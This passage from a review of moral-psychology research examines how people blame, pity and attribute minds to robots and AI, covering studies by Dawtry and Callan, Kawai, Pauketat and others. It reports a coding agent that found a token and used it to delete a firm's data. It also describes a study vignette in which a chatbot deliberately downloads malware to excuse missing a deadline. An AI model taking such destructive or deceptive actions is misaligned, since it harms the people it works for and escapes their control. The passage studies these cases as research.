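In each row, the high-agency machine is closer to the human than the low-agency one is. People judge a low-agency machine mostly by how much damage it does. They are more willing to forgive a high-agency machine for an accident, as they would a person, but they condemn it more for harm that seems deliberate. The predicted wrongness is the same for both machines when perceived intention (I) is 0.53, and more agency raises it only above that level.

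Zhang and colleagues' equations complicate the idea that agency increases blame. They predict that people will judge a more agentic machine's act less wrong, whereas participants in Dawtry and Callan's studies blamed more agentic machines more for accidents. One possible reason is that the equations compare machines at the same level of perceived intention (I). If people also see a high-agency machine as acting more intentionally, its predicted wrongness rises. At the median level of harm, for example, raising I from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the high-agency machine's predicted score to 0.422, above the low-agency machine's 0.394 at I = 0.2. Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues did not ask about blame. Someone could consistently say that a driver did nothing very wrong by swerving but was still to blame for driving too fast.

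The machine's feelings seem to have mattered less. No term involving experience was significant in both of the researchers' analyses. In one, harm counted slightly more against a machine that could feel. In the other, which allowed for stable differences between participants, harm counted less against such a machine, but this could easily have been chance. The lack of a reliable effect favours the cause-and-duty account only slightly, because the equations allow feelings to matter only by changing how much weight people give to harm and intention. They could partly miss a tendency to judge a feeling machine's acts slightly more harshly regardless of harm or intention.

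Zhang and colleagues also suggest that guilt, regret and remorse might matter even if feeling in general does not. To check perceived experience, they asked whether Alice could feel fear, was aware of things and had a personality. They did not ask about remorse, which is arguably the feeling most important to the whole-mind account. Their check on perceived agency included whether Alice could tell right from wrong, so a machine that scored high on it seemed able to understand morality as well as to plan. It therefore met one of the path model's conditions for blame.

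### A game with no obvious culprit

What the machine did is fairly clear in these stories, but Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied a situation in which people had to work out whether a bad result was the machine's fault or their own. Forty-eight Japanese participants in their twenties each played a game for small sums of money with a little robot called Sota, and also with a computer and a person.

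The game had ten rounds. In each, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. A player who asked for more while the other gave way won 100 yen, and the other won 20. If both asked for more, both lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything. The researchers falsely told participants that the average total was 500 yen. All three partners asked for more six times out of ten, in random order, so a participant who always asked for more would have made only 340 yen.

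Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the disappointing result and were responsible for it. The researchers subtracted each participant's self-rating from their rating of the partner. Participants who saw more agency in the robot tended to rate it lower, relative to themselves, on both cause (a correlation of −.40) and responsibility (−.43). Those who saw more feeling in it tended to rate it relatively higher on responsibility (.34). For the computer, the correlations were not significant.

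So perceived agency went with less blame here, the opposite of what Dawtry and Callan found. Kawai and colleagues think this is because it was unclear who had caused the failure. Someone who thinks the robot is good at planning may conclude that the mistake must have been their own. But in the factory accident, the robot clearly moved the rod, and the only doubt was whether it should have done better.

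Both results fit the path model, in which people look for a cause before they ask what the agent could have prevented. At PocketOS, everybody knew that the coding agent had deleted the data, but people disputed what had caused the Swedish reality show's disappearance. Believing that AI agents are very capable might make someone blame the PocketOS agent more, but also make them more inclined to believe that a human lost the television show.

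The link with feeling slightly supports the whole-mind account. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the robot was acting selfishly on its own emotions, or may have found a robot with feelings uncanny and so judged it more harshly. Joo also cites Young and Monroe (2019), who found that people who see more feeling in an AI trust its decisions in moral dilemmas more. Together these results suggest that feelings can make a machine seem more like a moral agent. But trust is different from blame, and someone who trusts a machine might blame it less when it fails.

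None of these studies found the effect that typecasting predicts, which is that people blame a machine less when they perceive more feeling in it. But people perceived so little feeling in most of the machines that this effect would have been hard to detect.

### When blame comes before the mind

It's also possible that the causation is reversed, and blame makes people see a mind in a machine. The furious employee at PocketOS, for example, might have thought of the coding agent as a clever autocomplete until it deleted her work. Then she wanted someone to be angry at, and started to say that it knew exactly what it was doing. If a researcher surveyed her and her colleagues that evening, those who blamed the agent most would also see the most mind in it, but the blame would have come first.

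Young and Waytz (2013) argue that people attribute minds both to entities that perform moral actions and to those acted on. Swiderska and Kuester describe an experiment in which participants credited a comatose patient, and even a corpse, with more mental capacities when someone had deliberately harmed them. That result is about victims, but people may also attribute more mental capacities to culprits.

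A similar dispute concerns free will. Clark and colleagues (2014) argued that the desire to punish wrongdoers leads people to believe in free will, reversing the usual assumption that people want to punish because they already believe in it. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) challenged this claim in *Not so Motivated After All?*. They tried to replicate the findings in three experiments and tested a rival explanation from attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour. The dispute matters for AI because, if the desire to punish can make people see more freedom in a human, it could presumably do the same for a machine.

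A third possibility is that the way a machine fails influences ratings of both its mind and its blame. *The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses* treats the type of failure as information customers use to judge a service robot's agency and experience. Customers may think a robot that lacks the ability to do a job couldn't help failing, but one that doesn't seem to be trying could have done better. Similarly, a coding agent that crashes halfway through a task looks incapable, while one that searches for a token and uses it to delete a volume looks more purposeful and more blameworthy. A correlation between these two judgements wouldn't mean that either had caused the other.

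In Joo's Study 1 and Dawtry and Callan's first two studies, participants knew about the harm when they rated the machine's mind, so blame may have influenced their ratings. Dawtry and Callan chose not to test this reverse explanation because earlier research had shown that perceived mental states affect blame, and because they saw no reason for people to blame robots more than machines unless robots first seemed more blameworthy. But people might blame a robot more because they distrust robots, and only afterwards decide that it had a mind. In the ABTAC study and Joo's two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions that participants read, so blame can't explain the difference between the groups.

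Unusually, Kawai and colleagues measured perceived mind both before and after the bad result. None of the ratings made before the game correlated significantly with blame for the robot; only ratings made afterwards did. At first sight this looks like reverse causation. Participants who blamed the robot for their losses may have decided that it was stupid and selfish, and so rated it lower on agency and higher on experience.

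However, if blame had changed how participants saw the robot, those who blamed it most should also have changed their ratings most during the game. These changes were only weakly related to blame for the robot, with correlations between −.16 and .05. With 48 participants, a correlation needs to be almost .3 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have known too little about the robot beforehand to give meaningful ratings, and then formed a clearer opinion over the ten rounds that influenced how much they blamed it.

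A cleaner test would keep the machine's behaviour the same and change only the outcome. Participants could read that a coding agent deleted a firm's database, and then either that the firm had a backup or that it lost everything. Neither version gives more reason than the other to think that the agent planned or understood what it did. If participants still attributed more agency to it when the data was lost, the harm would have led them to perceive more of a mind.

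### Weak correlations among mock jurors

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the mock-juror study, found little sign that people who see more mind in AI find it more at fault in a legal case, as they should if blame depends on perceived mind. The mind ratings correlated only weakly with the fault assigned to the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and both confidence intervals included zero.

The earlier experiments would lead us to expect a stronger correlation between perceived agency and blame. In the ABTAC study, a description that raised perceived agency by one standard deviation raised blame by a third of a standard deviation. If the same pattern held across people who differ in how much agency they see in AI, the correlation would be about .3. Among the ABTAC participants, it was .39.

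One likely reason for the gap is that the mock jurors rated everyday AI in general, while participants in the other studies rated the particular machine in the story. A juror might think that AI is mostly mindless and still believe that this system knew what it was doing. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) similarly suggest that changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgements, because people judging an immoral act consider whether that particular person could choose, rather than consulting their general belief. If the same is true of machines, general opinions about AI should be a poor predictor of how people will judge a particular case.

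About two-thirds of the mock jurors rated the AI's experience at zero, which would also weaken any correlation with blame, since identical ratings can't explain why some jurors blamed the AI more than others did. Dawtry and Callan's second study, where experience ratings were also close to the minimum, found similarly weak correlations between experience and blame (.11 for robots and .17 for machines). This explanation works less well for agency, which people are generally more willing to see in AI.

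The mock jurors were also answering a legal question. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* points out that moral blame differs from financial responsibility. A juror may be as angry with a chatbot as Joo's participants were with Tony, but assign it little fault because it has no money to pay the victim. Another juror may think the chatbot has no mind and still assign it a large share of the fault because its output caused the loss.

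## Whether people can see a machine as a victim

People think most machines feel very little, so a lack of sympathy for them is only weak evidence for typecasting. A better test is whether sympathy falls when a machine becomes more capable or has done something wrong.

### The edge of the moral circle

Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the boundary between those who matter morally to a person and those who don't. In one survey that Ladak and colleagues describe, people placed a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car at the fringes of their circles. In another, people showed the most concern for digital human brains and human-like robots, less for digital animal brains and animal-like robots, and the least for AI characters in video games. Resemblance to a living creature seems to matter a lot, which fits the robot puppy's high rating for moral patiency.

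People's behaviour also suggests limited concern for robots. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu, in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, adapted the experiment to use a robot as the victim, and participants had fewer concerns about abusing it than people have about abusing other people. But Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, cite studies in which people who watched someone mistreat a robot felt concern for it and became physiologically aroused.

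Economic games test what people do when generosity costs them money. In these games, people tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person, which researchers call the "machine penalty". The penalty may arise partly because people don't think they are hurting anyone. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier research in which people offered more money to systems that expressed emotions than to systems that seemed less able to feel. Still, a player may keep money from a computer simply because the computer has no use for it.

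People might also see a machine as wronged without thinking it was hurt. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* collected stories about people treating social robots well or badly. Treating a robot well often meant bringing it into human society, for example by befriending it or recognising it as a person. Someone who thinks this way could feel that an AI office assistant deserves better treatment without believing it can feel pain, and a survey with questions only about pain would miss this.

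### How harm changes a machine's apparent mind

Dyadic completion predicts that a cruel act will make people look for a victim, even if the only candidate is a machine. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested this with a robot as well as the comatose patient and the corpse. The robot, George, was described as a "highly complex social robot" (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). Participants saw more of a mind in George when they read that a research scientist had stabbed it with a scalpel.

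In a fifth experiment, Ward and colleagues found the opposite when the victim was a conscious person. Participants attributed less of a mind to the victim after someone had harmed them, as research on dehumanisation would predict. Harm may therefore raise a machine's apparent mind only as long as people think it has very little. If people came to see machines as clearly conscious, cruelty might make them see less of a mind in the victim.

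The result for George supports completion but is hard to reconcile with typecasting, which implies that a victim should seem less capable of agency. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants gave the victims "full" minds, which could exert self-control and plan for the future as well as feel hunger and emotion. On the rotated map, a victim like George would gain overall mind rather than lose agency.

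*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports two later experiments that replicated part of this effect. People who witnessed intentional harm to a robot thought it more capable of feeling pain. The researchers expected a stronger effect for a robot that could detect and simulate emotions, but found no strong evidence of one. They also didn't find that people thought it more wrong to harm such a robot. This suggests that people can see a machine as a victim even if it doesn't act hurt.

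A visible injury may have a similar effect. Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster studied robotic and human-like faces with and without a wound in *Avatars in Pain* (2018). In their 2020 experiment, 253 participants each saw a single computer-generated face, either human or robotic and either unmarked or badly burned. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

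| Rating | Robot, unmarked | Robot, burned | Human, unmarked | Human, burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind (taser) | 2.00 | 2.28 | 4.19 | 4.42 |
| Mind (flower) | 2.26 | 2.42 | 4.05 | 5.37 |
| Capacity for pain (taser) | 2.19 | 2.77 | 4.97 | 5.30 |
| Capacity for pain (flower) | 1.93 | 2.45 | 4.32 | 5.97 |
| Participant's empathy (taser) | 2.68 | 3.10 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Participant's empathy (flower) | 2.61 | 3.28 | 4.17 | 4.99 |

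Across all the pictures, the burn reliably raised ratings of mind, pain and empathy. However, the burned robot's mind rating was only 0.16 to 0.28 points above the unmarked robot's, and much of the overall difference in mind ratings came from the human who was offered a flower. The burn raised the robot's pain and empathy ratings more, by roughly half a point. Küster and Swiderska found no reliable difference between robots and humans in the burn's effect, but they say their study may have been too small to detect one.

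The taser and the flower produced no reliable difference in perceived mind. A defender of dyadic completion could reply that the theory also covers good deeds, and that a robot given a flower is a beneficiary. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) is consistent with this reply, since its participants saw more of a mind in a robot when they imagined helping it. But the taser, unlike the burn, did little to make the robot seem wronged. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), participants rated threatening the robot with the taser at 3.63, close to the midpoint, and threatening the human at 2.29.

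In the two experiments in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, people who saw a robot in a harmful situation felt more empathy for it, which made them like it more. But seeing the robot in that situation also separately made them like it less. The researchers suspect that the robot's human-like imperfection may have unsettled people.

### Corion's overtime

George and the burned avatar had no particular achievements or misdeeds. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis, is more useful for testing whether people can see a capable machine as a victim. After three pilot studies with 374 people, the researchers ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific. They preregistered the experiments, filing their plans before collecting data.

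All four experiments were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Experiment 1 had 254 participants and varied only Corion's autonomy. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, gave up its calculations and started reading about wind and heat. In the other version, it stayed off until someone turned it on to do a calculation.

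Everyone then read the same account of a working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was being blamed for a mistake and would have to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants rated how autonomous and sentient Corion was on scales from 0 to 100. They also answered two sets of questions about robots and AI in general, one about their treatment, such as whether they deserve respect, and the other about whether considerations of fairness apply to them.

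The description of an autonomous AI raised perceived autonomy from about 12 to 75, as intended. It also raised perceived sentience by about 30 points, or 1.30 standard deviations, although it was about independence and choosing goals rather than feelings. Participants who read it gave AI more moral consideration, by 0.44 standard deviations on treatment and 0.33 on fairness. These results contradict the prediction that greater autonomy will make people less concerned about how a machine is treated.

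In Experiment 2, 256 new participants read about Corion's feelings instead. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, while the other Corion felt nothing. The sentient description raised perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. It also raised the fairness score by 0.26, but the 0.24 increase on treatment was not quite statistically significant (p = .054).

In each of these experiments, participants had to guess whether Corion had the capacity that the description left out. Someone who reads that an assistant chooses its own goals may imagine a science-fiction robot and assume that it has feelings too. In Experiments 3 and 4, which had 741 and 1,451 participants, the researchers therefore specified both capacities, telling participants that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 3 named the capacities, while Experiment 4 described them without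 naming them, in case participants had different ideas of what the names meant.

The table gives effects in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate because they were converted from the published test statistics. "The other capacity" means perceived sentience in the autonomy columns and perceived autonomy in the sentience columns.

| Rating | Autonomy alone (Exp. 1) | Autonomy, both described (Exps. 3 and 4) | Sentience alone (Exp. 2) | Sentience, both described (Exps. 3 and 4) |
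|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other capacity | 1.30 | 0.26 and 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.45 and 0.43 |
| Treatment of AI | 0.44 | 0.22 and 0.24 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.41 and 0.28 |
| Fairness towards AI | 0.33 | 0.14 (not significant) and 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 and 0.24 |

When participants read about both autonomy and sentience, autonomy raised perceived sentience by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the increase in Experiment 1 therefore probably came from participants inferring sentience when the description didn't mention it. Autonomy still tended to increase moral consideration for AI. People gave AI more consideration after reading about an autonomous Corion that explicitly could not feel than after reading about a Corion with neither capacity.

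In Experiment 3, adding autonomy to a sentient Corion made no reliable difference to the treatment score (p = .336), although it should have reduced moral consideration if people find it hard to see agents as victims. In Experiment 4, a Corion with both capacities did not reliably receive the most consideration, so the effects of autonomy and sentience don't simply add up. Participants seem to have distinguished mainly between a Corion with some sort of mind and one with none.

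The researchers also combined all four experiments in a meta-analysis. Across 42 effects on seven measures, describing an AI as sentient had an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations, and describing it as autonomous had an average effect of 0.70. These averages are much larger than the effects on moral consideration because they include participants' ratings of the AI's autonomy and sentience, which checked whether they had absorbed the descriptions. Sentience still had the larger effect when the researchers left those ratings out.

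Describing AI as autonomous also made people see it as more of a threat in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The same description therefore made people more wary of AI and more willing to treat it fairly, so we shouldn't assume that people who fear AI lack moral concern for it. Someone could want a powerful assistant kept under close control and still think it wrong to blame it for others' mistakes.

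These experiments can't show how sorry people felt for Corion, because the moral questions were about AI in general. They also can't show whether the overtime made Corion seem like a victim, because every participant read about the same overtime. The story describes Corion being blamed for a mistake but not making one, so some participants may have seen it as wrongly accused.

### Differences between machines and changes in one machine

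Both Ladak and colleagues' survey and the Corion experiments suggest that perceived agency goes with more moral concern for machines, not less. Typecasting could still be right about what happens when a particular machine does wrong, because a pattern across machines may not hold for a single machine. For example, a comparison between typists would show that fast ones generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but it would not show that any typist will probably make more mistakes when trying to go faster.

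Suppose people rate a robot vacuum at 10 out of 100 for agency and 5 for feeling, and a companion robot at 50 for agency and 40 for feeling. The companion robot then deliberately breaks a visitor's finger, and people raise its agency rating to 60 and lower its feeling rating to 30, as typecasting predicts. Both ratings are still higher than the vacuum's, so in a survey comparing the two machines, the one rated higher for agency would also be rated higher for feeling.

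Random assignment doesn't remove this problem from the Corion experiments, because the researchers varied what kind of machine Corion was, not what it had done. Testing typecasting would require keeping the machine the same and changing its conduct.

### Robots that attack people

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments about a robot and an elderly man who trips or falls. In the first, 125 participants read about a care robot that either attacked the man or failed to support him. They attributed less agency and less consciousness to the robot that attacked, but about the same capacity to feel. Neither result fits moral typecasting, which predicts that a robot that attacks someone will seem more of an agent and less able to feel.

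In the second experiment, 112 participants saw pictures in which the robot threatened the man with a bat, reached out to help him or did nothing. They rated the helpful robot's capacity to feel at 3.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the robot that did nothing. Typecasting implies that the helper and the attacker should both seem less sensitive than the one that did nothing, just as Mother Teresa and Ted Bundy both seemed able to take pain, but the helper seemed more sensitive. However, its face may have looked frightened, which could have made it seem more emotional.

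In the third experiment, 129 participants watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked a man in the back or ran to help him. The attacker got lower ratings than the helper for agency, feeling and consciousness, whether it was a robot or a human. This matches dehumanisation better than typecasting, as Khamitov and colleagues had found for human wrongdoers. But the experiment had no neutral version, so it's unclear whether the kick lowered the ratings or the rescue raised them.

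The machine's lower standing may also affect how people see its victim. In the third experiment, participants thought the man suffered slightly more when he appeared with a human than with a robot (6.09 versus 5.68). Swiderska and Küster speculate that harm seems less serious when it comes from a lesser mind. If so, dyadic completion may be weaker when the culprit is a machine.

### An assistant that sabotages its office

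*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) comes closest to directly testing how a misdeed affects a machine's moral standing. In the first study, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human one in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted coworkers, many of whom got into trouble for poor performance. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and everybody carried on working.

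Participants then answered six questions about the assistant's moral patiency, such as whether it deserved respectful treatment. Manoli and colleagues report that sabotage lowered the ratings of both the human and the chatbot, as typecasting predicts, but lowered the human's more. The chatbot's rating may have fallen less partly because it had less room to fall.

However, the averages printed for the chatbot are higher after sabotage (3.45) than after ordinary work (3.23). These figures are probably a mistake. The averages for the human assistant, 5.53 and 5.89, are identical to those given for human assistants in general, which suggests that someone copied them from the wrong analysis. The published test statistic also implies an average drop of about 0.8 standard deviations across the two kinds of assistant, which the printed averages could not produce. The decrease is therefore probably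 real, but its size for the chatbot is uncertain.

Participants who read that a chatbot had sabotaged its office rated the moral patiency of chatbot assistants in general at 3.45, compared with 3.82 among those who read a neutral version. In a second study, 684 participants read about an assistant named Ezal, who was either an AI or a human. Ezal's sabotage reduced moral concern for AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not affect concern for humans in general when Ezal was human. A coding agent that deletes a database might therefore reduce sympathy for other AI systems too.

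Even if the chatbot's moral patiency fell, typecasting may not be the reason. The questions were partly about what the assistant deserved, and people may think a saboteur deserves less respect without thinking it feels less. Participants also thought the chatbot more likely to do wrong (4.53 against 2.63) but less likely to do good, such as saving someone in danger (3.58 against 4.45). This looks more like a judgement that the chatbot was bad than that it was more of a moral agent, with a greater capacity for right and wrong.

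### Sympathy for a guilty machine

No study seems to have presented a machine as a culprit and then measured how sorry people feel when something bad happens to it. Researchers have tried this with humans. Manoli and colleagues describe four experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which 421 participants withheld sympathy from immoral people who needed help, even when their immoral behaviour had nothing to do with their suffering.

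An equivalent experiment could use a companion robot that whimpers when hurt. One group would read that the robot deliberately tripped an elderly resident, a second that it pulled her away from a falling shelf, and a third that it delivered her post as usual. In all three versions, a stranger who doesn't know what it did kicks the robot down some stairs a week later. Participants would rate how much pain the robot felt, how sorry they were for it, whether it deserved the kick and how well it could plan.

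The kick has to be unrelated to the misdeed because sympathy depends partly on whether the robot caused its own suffering, as *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* points out. If the resident's son kicked the robot in revenge, people might feel less sorry for it simply because it had brought the kick on itself.

Typecasting, dehumanisation and the simpler idea that people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer could each explain a lack of sympathy. This table compares their predictions, all relative to the robot that delivered the post.

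| Explanation | Sympathy after the misdeed | Perceived pain after the misdeed | Perceived pain after the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Dehumanisation | Lower | Lower | The same or higher |
| Desert | Lower | The same | The same |

All three explanations predict less sympathy for the guilty robot, so measuring sympathy alone could not distinguish between them. The rescue is the most useful comparison because only typecasting predicts that a heroic robot will seem less able to suffer. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

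Anecdotal evidence suggests that heroism makes people feel sorrier for a machine. Küster and Swiderska mention soldiers who worked with mine-clearing robots and were upset to see one torn apart. This seems to count against typecasting, since the robot was both an agent and something to feel sorry for. But the soldiers had reason to be grateful to the robot, so they may have grieved for it as a comrade without believing that it felt pain.

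## Which moral emotions people direct at machines

A rating of a mine-clearing robot's capacity for pain would not capture the grief soldiers feel for it, and ratings of blame can also leave out what people feel. Someone who gives a coding agent 5 out of 7 for blame may be furious with it, or may just be identifying the source of the fault, as a mechanic might blame a worn brake pad. Resentment belongs to Strawson's participant stance, but the mechanic's judgment is compatible with his objective stance, so the same rating could reflect either stance.

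### What each attitude seems to require

The table pairs each attitude with the capacity people presumably must see in a machine before they feel that attitude toward it. "Tested" means researchers measured or varied that capacity, or something close to it, along with the attitude. "Predicted" means the pairing rests on theory or anecdote.

| Attitude towards the machine | Perceived capacity it should follow | Status |
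|---|---|---|
| Anger | None in particular, since people also get angry at the weather | Predicted |
| Resentment | Ill will, or indifference to the person harmed | Predicted |
| Indignation | Ill will or indifference towards somebody else, such as prejudice | Tested |
| Wish to punish | Agency, to deserve the penalty; experience, to suffer from it | Tested |
| Gratitude | Goodwill | Predicted |
| Praise | Agency, and perhaps a good motive | Partly tested, as credit for a painting |
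| Forgiveness | Experience, which remorse seems to require | Partly tested, as customer satisfaction |
| Pity | Experience | Tested |
| Guilt | Experience, which makes it possible to hurt the machine | Predicted |

Neither agency nor experience fully covers goodwill and ill will. A machine that planned brilliantly but cared about nothing would bear nobody ill will. It would be indifferent to people only as a thermostat is, and indifference usually hurts only when it comes from someone who could have cared. So people won't necessarily resent a machine that they rate high in agency.

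Fear is missing from the table because it doesn't depend on how the machine regards anyone. A hiker can be afraid of a bear without resenting it. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that people see robots as threats when the robots could criticise or replace them, and as friends when the robots serve them. On this view, fear depends on what a machine can do, which fits the finding that people felt more threatened by AI after reading about an autonomous assistant. The article also lists a study that, according to its title, found workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human. Spite is closer to resentment than to fear, since a spiteful person wants to get back at somebody.

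### The same act by a person and by a machine

People sometimes blame a machine more than they would blame a person for the same thing. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, review many experiments on car crashes. When a self-driving car crashes on its own, people judge the crash to be more severe and less acceptable than a comparable one by a human driver, and they blame the car more. (When a driver and a semi-autonomous car both fail, people usually blame the driver more.)

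The extra blame may reflect higher expectations of the car rather than more resentment. In a representative sample of US drivers that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, the median driver claimed to be in the top quarter and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Rating themselves this highly, these drivers wanted self-driving cars to be very safe. Someone with such a high standard could blame a car heavily for a crash because it fell short of that standard, much as they would fault a defective product.

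It is not clear whether the pattern extends beyond driving, and some results go the other way. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 US residents about a legal offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human. Participants answered on a four-point scale, which the averages imply ran from 0 to 3:

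| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People saw little more than a quarter as much awareness in the machines as in the humans, but wanted well over half as much punishment for them. Ratios on a four-point scale are rough, but people seem to keep much of their wish to punish even when they see little awareness.

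People may also apply different rules to machines. In a dilemma where an agent can sacrifice one person to save several, people usually blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing to. Bonnefon and colleagues report that this difference disappears or reverses when a machine decides. A machine can therefore get more or less blame than a human, depending on which choice it makes.

### Discrimination and suspected motives

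In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues predicted that people would be less outraged by a sexist algorithm than by a sexist recruiter, because they would seldom suspect an algorithm of prejudice. Hiring leaves a lot of room for such suspicion, because when a recruiter prefers a man, it is often hard to tell whether he was better qualified or the recruiter was sexist. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues also considered two good reasons to expect more outrage at the algorithm. It can turn away thousands of applicants, while a biased recruiter may turn away hundreds, and people tend to judge unusual wrongs more harshly than common ones.

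Bigman and colleagues' first study drew on a screening tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. The tool marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given applicants one to five stars and discriminated against women. Across eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to people being less likely to suspect an algorithm of prejudice. People were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated.

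In another of the studies, which sampled Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm than by a person, so ignorance of how software picks up bias probably doesn't explain the difference. In a further study, participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices. This would make sense if outrage is a response to contempt for women, since those programmers could plausibly be sexist.

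*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found something similar for blame. When an AI system gave a discriminatory explanation for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself. A human who gave the same explanation would nearly be admitting wrongdoing, but participants seem to have taken the AI's explanation as evidence about the people behind the system.

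However, people don't always see algorithms as free of prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This is only a short conference abstract, but Bigman worked on both projects, so it is hard to dismiss as a rival's result. Perceived motives affected how people reacted in both sets of studies, but participants attributed worse motives to algorithms than to people in this set and better ones in the other. The outrage gap may therefore depend on how researchers describe the algorithm.

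*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) traces some outrage about biased AI partly to the dehumanisation people feel when a machine with no understanding of fairness or justice makes decisions that seem to call for a human. This outrage may not concern the machine's motives. A rejected applicant who feels this way is angry that nobody with a conscience looked at her application, and her indignation is directed at whoever handed the decision to a machine.

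### Robots that know what they are doing

Someone can doubt that an algorithm is sexist and still believe that a robot knows it is doing harm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this with 513 US participants, who each read one of twelve versions of a story. In the story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody falls ill.

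Participants thought Jarvis's action was wrong if he knew about the pollution and not wrong if he didn't, and it hardly mattered whether he was an employee, a firm or a robot. They blamed the firm about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, though in one version the difference wasn't significant. To about the same degree as for the other two, they thought the robot knew about the pollution and wanted it.

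Even when Jarvis knew, the average rating for wanting to pollute was below the midpoint, so participants mostly thought it knew about the pollution but did not want it. People might still resent a robot for its indifference, as they might resent an employee who uses a fertiliser knowing that it is poisoning the neighbours.

People might also say that a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech. To test this, Stuart and Kneer used the story again and asked participants how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If talk of a robot's knowledge were metaphorical, participants should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or the more cautious "had information" when Jarvis was a robot. Instead, their agreement followed much the same pattern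 for all three kinds of agent.

This is good evidence that people don't spontaneously interpret the knowledge as a metaphor, but weaker evidence that they take it literally. The story included the words "Jarvis knows this", so participants may only have been repeating what they had read. The statements also don't exclude one another, because anyone who knows about the pollution also has information about it. A participant could have agreed with all four without thinking much about the quotation marks. Making people choose a single statement would be a stricter test.

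Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people tend to blame a human more when an act turns out badly. The drop in blame was just significant for the robot that knew (p = .047) and not quite significant for the one that didn't (p = .078).

Stuart and Kneer offer three explanations, none of which involves resenting the robot. They favor the idea that real victims make people look for a human who is really responsible, whereas a near miss leaves them free to blame the robot. They also suggest that people may use blame to teach, correcting the robot after a near miss but turning to the humans in charge after a disaster. Or people may want to make an example of someone, and blaming one robot won't deter other robots.

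The effect didn't recur in Kneer and Stuart's other experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. They gave 347 participants a similar story in which Jarvis was always a robot and always used the fertiliser despite knowing of a 20% risk of pollution. Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much participants blamed Jarvis (p = .418). The idea that people excuse robots for disasters needs more evidence, since the first result was borderline and the other experiment didn't repeat it.

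This experiment was mainly meant to find out how sophisticated a robot has to be before people blame it. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. The intermediate version had all of these concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what humans were thinking (theory of mind). The most advanced version also had something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

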